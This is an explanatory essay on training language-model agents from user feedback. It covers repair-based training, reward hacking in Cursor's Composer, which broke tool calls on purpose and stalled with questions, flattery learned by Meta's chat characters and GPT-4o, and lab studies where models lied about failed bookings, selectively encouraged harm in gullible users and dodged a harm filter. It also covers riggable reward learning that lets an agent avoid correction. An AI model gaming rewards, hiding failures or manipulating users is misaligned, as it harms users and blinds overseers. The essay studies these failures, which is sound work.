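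If the model was at fault, CARE cuts the conversation at the model's first wrong decision and writes a minimal repair using only what the model could have known at that point. Suppose a tool reported that a courier hadn't yet picked up an order, and the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The repair removes that unsupported claim but must not add a delivery status learned later. CARE also judges each repair by the company policy in force at the time and keeps that policy in the training example, as in the refund case above.

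The model doesn't copy the repaired answer. It writes a new answer of its own, while a frozen copy of the same model, called the teacher, sees the diagnosis and the repair. At each token the teacher's probabilities $q(v)$ show what the model would have favored had it known about the mistake. Training moves the model's own probabilities $p(v)$ toward them by reducing

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \sum_{v} q(v)\,\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}\right)$$

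where the sum covers the teacher's 32 likeliest tokens. Where the diagnosis makes no difference, $p$ and $q$ are nearly equal and the model hardly changes.

The team tested every version on the same 559 simulated conversations. The agent passed a case if it took the required steps, broke no rule and left the order in the right state. The outside model then checked the same conversations for bad decisions along the way. The last column compares the share of real customers who gave four or five stars with the share for GPT-5.4 in the same weeks.

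| Version | Simulated cases passed | Bad cases found | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repairs | 93.0% | 6.4% | −4.6 points |
| Round 1 | 93.1% | 4.4% | −8.0 points |
| Round 2 | 94.6% | 4.7% | −4.9 points |
| Round 3 | 95.3% | 4.5% | −3.1 points |
| Round 4 | 95.2% | 4.1% | +0.3 points |
| Round 5 | 94.1% | 2.0% | +1.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.6% | |

The fall in bad cases is the most impressive figure but the least trustworthy, because the inspection procedure that counted them also chose the failures the model trained on, though from different conversations. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what the inspector marks as bad. The share of simulated cases passed, which depends on what happened to the order rather than on anyone's opinion, rose by only about one point. Satisfaction, a more independent check, fell further behind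 GPT-5.4 after the first round, when bad cases had already dropped by a third, and ended about level with it. Neither of the last two differences is statistically significant, and the early periods had few ratings.

Jiang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 alongside every version, which controls for changes in customers, couriers and software. But they didn't keep the original in-house model running, and engineers fixed parts of the surrounding software between versions, so the trend down the table can't be attributed to training alone.

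In a separate, more controlled comparison, the team started from the fourth-round model and trained it on the same 280 repairs in three ways. Imitating the repaired answers made the model call tools without stopping. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the repair to the original mistake, produced an agent that handed customers to a human in its first reply. This agent passed only 15% of the simulated cases, but it had slightly fewer bad cases than CARE's own method (1.88% against 1.97%) because giving up at once left it little opportunity to do anything wrong. If the team had counted only bad cases, it would have released this agent by mistake. It instead averages the pass rate with the share of cases that weren't bad, which gave this agent 57 out of 100 and CARE's 96.

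The simulated test also partly protects against disappearing evidence. Software generates the test from the company's current policy to cover the decisions that policy calls for, so a problem can stay in the test after customers stop running into it. The team has not yet tested whether new versions still follow older policies, and it acknowledges that it has argued for the benefit of training on several policies at once but has not measured it.

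### When a small model learns from its users

CARE depends on a powerful outside model to confirm failures. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tests a small model that has to rely on its own judgment or its users' reactions. It covers 127 simulated "lives" of 14 days to a year. In most of them, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 purchases a day in WebShop, a simulated online store, and trained every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. If the judge rejected an attempt, the model could usually try once more with the user's comment as a hint, and it also trained on the second attempt if that succeeded. Most mornings it took an exam on 50 purchases it never trained on.

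The first experiment compared judges over 14 days. The model started at about 13 points out of 100 and stayed near 14 without training. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model reached 63. When the model judged its own work, its score rose to 55 within a week and then fell to 27. Giving it the user's reaction as well didn't help, and in a version that ran for a year the score ended at 5, with three of five lives at 0. The decline occurred with all four designs of the trainable part of the model, including some meant to protect old learning.

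Kongsilp then gave the job to a separate, fixed model that processed the users' reactions. The simulated users now behaved more like real people, who often thank an assistant for a failed attempt. In three of five lives, the model wrongly classified between one and three of these thank-yous as approval on the first night. One user who had received nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and the model gave the attempt full marks. All three lives scored between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

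These models had stopped buying anything. There was little to learn in WebShop beyond completing a purchase, which the untrained model did on only 19% of exam tasks. Like the bank that stops lending, the collapsed models were stuck because they had no successes left to learn from, though in their case polite customers had caused the collapse.

A revised reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, compared with 15.8% for its predecessor. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but only between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most a tenth of the attempts they learned from were failures. They had learned from about two attempts a day, while the judge that knew the true outcome accepted about 20. The small number of lessons may explain the drop, but an earlier version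 of the reader had supplied even fewer, and most of its lives held up for two weeks. To test this, Kongsilp suggests limiting the judge that knew the true outcome to two lessons a day.

The last experiment used τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test in which customers can't see whether the agent changed their booking correctly, so they sincerely thanked it for work it had done wrong. The reader of their reactions interpreted them correctly, but 80% of the examples it chose for retraining were failures. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks completed by models with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 23% to 4%. No reader of reactions could have prevented this, because the customers didn't know the work was wrong.

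Models of the same size also got worse when the judge knew the true outcome, falling from 23% to 13% overall. They improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks, which supplied about three-quarters of the lessons because the models learned from their successes and succeeded most often at these tasks. They fell from 11% to 6% on retail tasks, a change within the noise, and from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which they never practiced. The experiment had only three lives per condition and none without training, so it is uncertain how much of the decline came from the choice of lessons.

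Across 97 of the two-week lives, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, since a model that has collapsed can only produce failures. The first night gives better evidence because all the lives started at a similar level. Seven of 20 lives that used a reader learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven had final scores between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 finished below 28, and it had never learned anything.

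The study doesn't fully isolate the judge's effect, because the judge that was given the outcome was also the only one whose model got no second attempts. All the users were simulated, and the instructions for the revised reader included an example almost identical to the farewells that the previous reader had misread. Larger models may also be better at judging themselves. CARE's model is about 50 times as large as the one in most of these experiments, but CARE also used reviewed failures and a release test, so the two studies don't show which difference mattered.

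### Storing the lessons outside the weights

Developers can avoid retraining by giving an unchanged model a written memory. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this on 97 banking tasks, each attempted four times. After each attempt, the agent could write a short rule for future use. Its success rate over the four attempts was 1.6 times that of an agent without the memory when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. With these corrections, it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without the memory never solved. These figures are for the open model Mistral Large. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 25% to 40% with corrections.

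A written rule remains in the memory after the failure stops, and someone can read it, date it and delete it when the policy changes. But in Tablan and colleagues' experiment, the agent attempted the same tasks again after seeing the correct actions, so the larger gain partly measures whether it could look up an answer it had already received. The feedback was also always right, unlike the thanks from Kongsilp's customers, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. The experiment shows that an agent can store a correction and use it again, but it can't show whether the agent would do as well with new tasks and mistaken users.

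## Learning to avoid the correction instead of the failure

The rate of recorded failures is the failure rate $f$ times the reporting rate $e$, so training that penalizes recorded failures rewards a policy for lowering either one. For small changes,

$$\frac{\Delta(ef)}{ef} \approx \frac{\Delta e}{e} + \frac{\Delta f}{f}$$

so a 10% cut in either factor earns the same improvement, and training tends to lower whichever factor moves more easily. Suppose a coding agent fails on 20% of tasks and users report half of those failures. Better code that brings failures down to 18% cuts the recorded rate from 10% to 9%. A message that all tests have passed, whether or not the agent ran any, might cut the share of failures that users report from 50% to 30%. That would bring the recorded rate down to 6% without any better code.

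This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. The system doesn't need to plan this, because training reinforces whatever drew fewer penalties. The simulated lander, for example, learned to avoid emergency stops by staying in the air.

### Broken tool calls and too many questions

Cursor ran into this problem twice while training Composer on live sessions. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a tool call in an exact format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to emit broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

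In a simplified version, a success earns +1, a failure −1 and a discarded attempt 0. If the agent's chance of success is $p$, a real attempt earns on average

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

which is below 0 whenever $p$ is below one half. On those tasks a broken call pays better.

Training can make an output more common even if every example of it is discarded. Suppose the agent makes a real attempt with probability $q$ and a broken call otherwise, and the broken calls are discarded. A basic reinforcement learning update on the remaining attempts changes the log-odds of a real attempt, on average, in proportion to $q(1-q)(2p-1)$. If $p$ is below one half, this is negative, so real attempts become rarer and broken calls become more common, because the two probabilities add up to 1.

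Many training methods first subtract the average reward, which can make matters worse. If the agent succeeds on 80% of its recorded attempts, its average reward is 0.6, and any task with less than an 80% chance of success pushes it toward broken calls. As the agent drops those tasks, its average reward rises, which raises the threshold.

Breaking tool calls on hard tasks would raise an agent's recorded success rate if those tasks were left out of the record. Suppose an agent gets 1,000 tasks, of which 700 are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and 300 are hard, with a 30% chance. If it attempts them all, it succeeds 720 times and fails 280 times. If it breaks its tool calls on the hard tasks, its record shows 630 successes and 70 failures. Its recorded success rate rises from 72% to 90%, but its users get 90 fewer finished tasks.

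Cursor fixed this by including broken tool calls as negative examples. If a broken call also carries a penalty of 1, a real attempt is better as long as it has any chance of success.

In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward comes from its edits, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a change, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

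Jackson and colleagues don't describe the new formula, but a small penalty for each question would reverse the incentive. Suppose the agent earns +1 for a good edit and −1 for a bad one, and loses 0.2 for each question. If one question raises the chance of a good edit from 60% to 90%, the expected reward from the edit rises from 0.2 to 0.8, which more than makes up for the penalty. A second question that raises the chance from 90% to 92% adds only 0.04, so the agent shouldn't ask it. Without the penalty, the agent should ask both.

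Cursor had used the same arithmetic on purpose in an earlier product. Its Tab model suggests code while a developer types, and bad suggestions are distracting. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give an example in which the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for a suggestion is then $p - 0.25$, where $p$ is the chance that the developer accepts it, so the model should show nothing when $p$ is below 25%.

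With a more complex version of this reward, the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28$ is about 1.01, developers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and the suggestions the model dropped were mostly ones they would have rejected. Making no suggestion does little harm there because nobody asked for one. But a developer who asks for a refund feature and gets a broken tool call loses something that a reward of 0 doesn't count.

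### Do real users make reward hacking easier to catch?

In Cursor's A/B tests of Composer 1.5, live training increased the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and cut response time by 10.3%. The agent may have improved if it took on the same work as before, but it could also have more of its edits survive by avoiding risky ones, and users may be less likely to complain when it asks a question instead of making an edit. Cursor doesn't report whether the number of completed tasks changed, which would help distinguish improvement from avoidance.

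Jackson and colleagues concede that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit a flaw anywhere between data collection and the reward calculation. They argue that live training also makes hacking more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users object when their work isn't done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

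In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for the next version of Composer, says that a model can sometimes work out that a simulated environment is fake and try tricks there to get more reward.

The argument holds for failures that users can see, provided that someone connects what the users see to the training. Cursor's first case did not meet the second condition. A broken tool call is obvious, but the filter removed it before users' displeasure could count against it. In the second case, Cursor caught the problem by tracking how often the agent edited code, which did not depend on complaints. The argument also does not cover errors that users overlook. For example, an agent that learned to write more convincing but equally faulty refund code would get fewer bug reports.

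### Meta's chat characters

Meta found similar problems in a product where success is harder to define. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a language model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was engagement. Meta measured its breadth, roughly the share of people who engage on an average day, and its depth, the amount of engagement among those who engage at all. (Depth alone would be a poor target. If half the users spend 10 minutes and half spend 30, the average is 20, and it rises to 30 if all the lighter users leave.)

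The main reward came from a model trained on hired annotators' comparisons of pairs of responses. Meta also trained models to predict what users would do after a response, such as continue the conversation or press thumbs-up. In a small study, the predictions for those two signals agreed well with the main reward model about which versions were better, but Nie and colleagues found these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward.

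Users often gave their thumbs-up to a concrete answer and not to the clarifying question that came before it. A model trained on these ratings therefore scored questions too low and favored long-winded answers, the opposite of the error in Cursor's reward. Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people thank each other and say good night, so the model learned to reward flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT after the GPT-4o update.

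Ratings also differed by activity. If, for example, 90% of ratings in romantic role-play were positive and 60% in image generation, a model could predict ratings fairly well by recognizing the activity, without judging the response. A chatbot trained on those predictions could then get higher predicted ratings by turning conversations romantic. The signal models also gave too much weight to how happy the user was before the response.

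Meta ended up using these predictions only to help rank candidate responses. The chat model writes several answers to a message, and the next version learns to imitate the highest-ranked one. This leaves training less room to exploit flaws in the predictions, because the ranking can only choose among answers that the candidate models already write.

The annotators' reward model also had flaws, which showed in version 12. Before release, Meta checks how often the reward model scores a new version's responses above the old one's. For successful versions, this win rate was usually between 50% and 65% on messages from real users. For version 12 it was 70.7% on those messages but 43.7% on messages from Meta's internal testers. In a week-long test with users, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed (+0.05%). Emoji use had also jumped around that time. Training had pushed the chat model toward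 responses unlike those the annotators had judged, and the reward model's scores were no longer reliable for such responses.

Meta now keeps the win rate below 65%, aims for 60%, and treats a large gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning. Engagement rose again with the next three versions. One failure is weak evidence for an exact cutoff. The gap seems to be a better warning sign than the cutoff, because a version that really is much better should win on both kinds of traffic.

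A model's style can drift for reasons other than the reward. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so that it couldn't favor them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the chat model copying the style of earlier messages in each conversation.

Other projects have met the same difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used a model that predicts how often users will give a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, its predictions had a 0.95 correlation with the real rate, but the paper warns that on its own the score mainly captures a positive tone. A correlation across past versions is also weak evidence about future versions trained on the score, because training pushes them toward responses where the score and users' reactions differ.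 *PushGen* (2025), which generates phone notifications for videos, found that people click on notifications with celebrities' names and specific numbers. Its developers decided against reinforcement learning for now because it could teach the system to invent such details.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) argues for training on users' actual behavior, which raised a video recommender's watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for a learned reward model. The report says this also reduces the risk of reward hacking. Training on real behavior removes one source of error, the reward model's bad guesses about unfamiliar outputs, which is what went wrong with version 12. Another source remains, because people still press thumbs-up when saying goodbye and click on names. Measuring watch time can't reveal that kind of error if the reward already favors watching.

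Predicting several behaviors separately makes such errors easier to find. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) does this over several lengths of time. If one behavior rises while another falls, developers can see which one the model is exploiting and change its weight.

### When a few users reward manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had anticipated much of this in a laboratory study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on the reactions of simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations, another language model rated its responses as a user might, and the researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated responses using a method called KTO. KTO needs only a good or bad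 label for each output, such as a thumbs up or down, not a comparison between two outputs.

In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users rated the assistant badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had gone through, to ask for more details as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and gave it good ratings if it encouraged them. The chatbot began to do so within a few rounds, despite its safety training against this.

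Real users probably wouldn't all reward such advice, so the researchers made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful responses could win their approval. With just 2% of users gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving everyone else sensible advice. Users' backgrounds contained clues, such as being gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted in versions that didn't state these traits openly.

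A small group of gameable users is enough because the model can treat them differently from everyone else. Suppose sensible advice earns an average rating of 7 out of 10 from all users, while encouragement earns 9 from the 2% who are gameable and 2 from the rest. Encouraging everyone would earn an average of 2.1. Encouraging only the gameable users and giving everyone else sensible advice would earn 7.04, slightly more than giving everyone sensible advice. A company watching its average rating would see almost no change.

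Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harm to therapy users but made the model look safer on standard tests. The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage users from making them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. The filter caught lies more easily than hints. Penalizing only detected misconduct can favor misconduct that goes undetected.

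Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original, because the tests contained nothing resembling the users it had learned to exploit. A random audit of 1,000 real conversations would include about 20 with gameable users, so it would do better than these tests if the auditors could recognize bad advice.

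All of these users were simulated. In one setting, which the researchers call unrealistic, users who followed harmful advice had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly. The researchers argue that the result still matters if a small minority of real people react this way in some situations. That seems a modest assumption about people seeking support for a bad decision, though the study can't show how common such people are or how clearly a real chat history identifies them.

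### A later test with more models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated the experiment in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, using 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and three of the settings, each adapted so that half the users were gameable. They measured how much more harmfully a model treated gameable users than others. One language model simulated the users' ratings and a different one judged the harm, so a model couldn't score well just by pleasing its judge.

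The harmful pattern appeared again, but its relation to model size depended on the setting. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy chatbot setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and the largest gap). They exploited users more when acting as a general chatbot for people considering something harmful for the first time (+0.81), and they also flattered people's political views more (+0.72).

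Further experiments traced the reversal to features of the settings, including the chatbot's role and whether it received an explicit description of the user. The therapy instructions described the user's character, but in the other two settings the model had to infer from someone's writing that they wanted validation or had fixed political views. Larger models are probably better at that, so greater ability can make a model more selective in its harm, although safety training sometimes has the stronger effect. With only eleven models from a handful of families, it's unclear how far either trend extends.

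Most safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would learn to exploit users. Sycophancy scores, where higher means safer, did predict this for the general chatbot (correlation −0.87). But general capability predicted it about equally well there (+0.90), so the sycophancy test may add little beyond that.

The training method also mattered. The earlier study collected 160 conversations per round and trained on the ten best and ten worst. If the model gives a harmful response 1% of the time, a round contains one or two, and very high ratings would put them among the ten best. Eshuijs and colleagues instead had the model write five responses to the same message and learn from the differences between their ratings. At the same 1% rate, 95% of messages would produce no harmful response to reinforce. This gives a well-behaved model some protection, but 300 messages from gameable users would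 still produce about 15 groups with a harmful response in them. The protection disappears if developers train the model on outputs from another source, which it might never have written itself.

### Choosing who gives the feedback

Composer exploited a scoring rule that stayed the same until Cursor changed it. A different problem arises when a system's actions influence what the scoring rule will be. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximize it.

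In their example, a child decides whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent. If the parent says "banker", the child adopts the banker's reward function $R_B$, which is easy to satisfy and yields 10. If the parent says "doctor", the child adopts $R_D$, which yields 1. The child has two actions, asking the mother or asking the father.

Suppose the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who wants the most reward asks the mother. The child has then chosen a reward function while appearing to learn it, so the learning process is *riggable*.

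To define this exactly, let $h$ be the history of the agent's actions and observations, and let $P(R \mid h)$ be the probability that the learning process assigns to reward function $R$ after that history. A process is unriggable if the average reward function

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. In the example it is $R_B$ if the child asks the mother and $R_D$ if the child asks the father, so the process fails the test.

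Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Whichever parent the child asks, the average is $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$, and the process is unriggable. It is still *influenceable*, because if the parents happen to disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines the result. In an uninfluenceable process, the state of the world $\mu$ fixes the probabilities of the reward functions, and the history only provides evidence about $\mu$:

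$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The example meets this condition if the parents always agree. Asking either one then simply reveals what both think.

Ruling out rigging isn't enough to prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets the reward if its side loses. The program is still rewarded for a white win half the time and for a black win the other half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program will choose the swap.

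A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whatever she answers. Asking the father then gives a higher reward by the banker's standard (10 against 9) and by the doctor's (1 against 0). The child still asks the mother, because asking her leads to a reward of 9 as a banker, while asking the father leads to a reward of 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that maximizes its expected reward never chooses such an action if its process is unriggable.

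Another of their experiments comes closer to an AI system that avoids correction. An agent on a small grid could fetch money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and could first ask its parents which career to pursue. Both parents would have said "doctor", but until it asked, the agent considered the two careers equally likely. It avoided its parents and went straight for the money, expecting a reward of 4.9. Under the doctor's reward, it scored −0.1, whereas fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

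The paper's remedy is to base the reward on what people would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. For example, an agent might be told to satisfy whatever goal its owner would have written down an hour from now if the agent had never been switched on. The agent could still pressure the owner or forge the note, but neither would change what the owner would have written if the agent had stayed off.

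This is a serious drawback for any system that learns from corrections. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so developers have to specify an uninfluenceable one carefully in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Cursor repaired Composer by changing the reward after seeing what the agent did. If it had given up the ability to make such changes, the flaw would have remained.

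An agent won't necessarily rig a process that is riggable. The agents in the paper know how their actions affect the reward function and plan accordingly. A coding agent whose reward depends only on the current short session has nothing to gain by influencing next month's reward function, though it can still influence the user who is about to rate it.

### Feedback after the consequences

An assistant has the most influence over its ratings when users rate an answer before they know how it turned out. An immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and the assistant's own words shape that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing users the outcome before they rate the answer.

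Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and one television has a 20% chance of offering it. A suitable purchase is worth 1 to the shopper and an unsuitable one −1. If a shopping assistant states confidently that the television has 8K, the shopper may be 95% sure of it and value the purchase at $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$. The purchase's true expected value is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$. Training therefore rewards the confident claim if the shopper rates the assistant immediately, but penalizes it on average if the shopper gives the rating after delivery.

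Waiting for real purchases is slow and could harm people, so RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) has a language model predict the outcome and shows that prediction to whoever rates the conversation. If the predicting model never sees what the assistant told the shopper, the assistant can't make the prediction more favorable by lying, though the prediction may still be wrong. For example, if the predicting model wrongly puts the chance of 8K at 30%, the purchase's predicted value is −0.4 whatever the assistant says.

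The researchers trained shopping assistants on simulated customers, who rated them either immediately or after seeing a simulated outcome. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant with 200 people, who each had to find a product with a required feature. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5, then rated it again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

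| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought. A company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

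The test conditions were favorable, with ten shopping scenarios, pre-written replies, and a single fact that determined whether each purchase was right. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple prediction may not capture the consequences of advice that unfolds over many stages. Career advice, for example, can't be checked against a product page. The simulation also has to include the relevant fact. If the predictor lacks information about a defect, its simulation can't reveal it.

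Hindsight can also be one-sided. In the study, shoppers learned whether a product was suitable only if they bought it. An assistant that talked people out of good purchases would therefore look better than it should, because they would never find out what they had missed. The researchers also trained some assistants with complete information about the outcomes, which removes this problem in a simulation, but that information is rarely available in a shop.

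When developers wait for real outcomes, the feedback they get is about an older version of the model. Meta trained the same model on messages from users of its latest version and, separately, on messages from users of earlier versions. The recent messages led to 10.6% more depth of engagement and 1.6% more breadth. Jackson and colleagues expect Cursor's feedback to slow down, because agents will work alone for hours before the user returns. They think the feedback will also become clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That would help with a feature that plainly doesn't work, but a user who only looks over the result could still approve the invoicing program that subtracts every refund twice.

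## Rollbacks and rule changes after public failures

Some failures are so conspicuous that a company withdraws a model or a feature within days. Outsiders seldom learn what happened inside the company, but OpenAI published two accounts after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in its chatbot ChatGPT. It first released a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

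### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement with users). The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

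Before release, the model did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks didn't test for it. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

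The A/B test was a poor check on this update because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings, which the update had also trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore have done well on the test.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behavior problems even when A/B results look good.

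### Which change was at fault?

OpenAI's rollback removed three changes together without identifying which of them caused the sycophancy. Three changes can be combined in eight ways, and a rollback compares only having all three with having none. OpenAI had also assessed each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. But it had no release test for sycophancy, so it could have missed a change that was harmful on its own.

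OpenAI's early assessment is that the combination of changes may have tipped the balance toward flattery. If so, the failure may have no single cause. Suppose the primary signal prevents flattery as long as it makes up at least 70% of the total reward, and each of three changes takes 12 points from its share. The share is 88% with one change, 76% with two and 64% with all three. Any one or two of the changes would therefore pass testing, and removing any one of the three would fix the problem.

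To find out which changes caused the sycophancy, a developer would have to train three more versions, each leaving out one change, and test them all. If only the version without the thumbs reward isn't sycophantic, the thumbs reward was necessary for the failure. If none of the three is sycophantic, the combination caused it. Public complaints can't replace this test. They can't even separate the effect of Sunday night's new prompt from that of Monday's rollback, which came less than a day later.

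### Was GPT-5 too cold?

OpenAI carried the correction further in GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025. During training, it scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), sycophancy on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of responses was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users. The GPT-4o used for comparison dated from after the rollback, so GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than a model OpenAI had already corrected. The score on fixed conversations is weaker evidence than the A/B tests because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 against a similar score.

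OpenAI removed GPT-4o for most users at the same time, and many of them protested that the new model was cold, uncreative or unreliable. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. Many users also objected to losing their choice of model without notice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so we can't tell from them how common these views were among hundreds of millions of users.

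Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave way after a day. In a post of 8 August that Willison (2025) reproduces, he promised that subscribers to the Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o. He also admitted that the software that chooses between GPT-5's models had broken the day before, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some of the first complaints were therefore about a fault that OpenAI fixed almost at once. That fault probably doesn't explain the whole reaction, though. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that opinion in roughly the first nine days correlated at 0.78 with its results for a much longer period. (If the longer period includes those nine days, some of that correlation is automatic.)

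On 15 August OpenAI made GPT-5 itself warmer, adding touches such as "Good question". The announcement, quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, reported "no rise in sycophancy" in internal tests but gave no figures. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that OpenAI hadn't explained how praising users' questions differs from sycophancy. A test that doesn't count brief praise as sycophancy can't detect an increase in such praise. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) followed in November, with a default model that the company described as warmer still.

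This looks like an overcorrection, similar to the caution setting that swings back and forth under repeated retraining, but the same complaints could come from two groups of users who want different things. On a hypothetical warmth scale from 0 to 10, the April update might be a 9 and GPT-5 a 2. If everyone wants about 5, OpenAI overshot, and a model in the middle will please them all. If half want 3 and half want 8, those who want 3 complain in April, those who want 8 complain in August, and a model at 5.5 leaves both groups somewhat dissatisfied.

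Complaints are weak evidence for distinguishing these cases, because OpenAI hears mostly from people unhappy with the current version. Asking the same people about both models helps. Surge AI, which sells training data and human evaluations to AI developers, did this at its own expense. Its 490 paid evaluators held 850 personal conversations, such as venting or seeking sensitive life advice, without knowing which model wrote which response. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. Surge AI calls this a clear preference for GPT-4o, but if people had no preference overall, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The evaluators found some sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's responses and 2% of GPT-5's, which supports OpenAI's claim of a large reduction.

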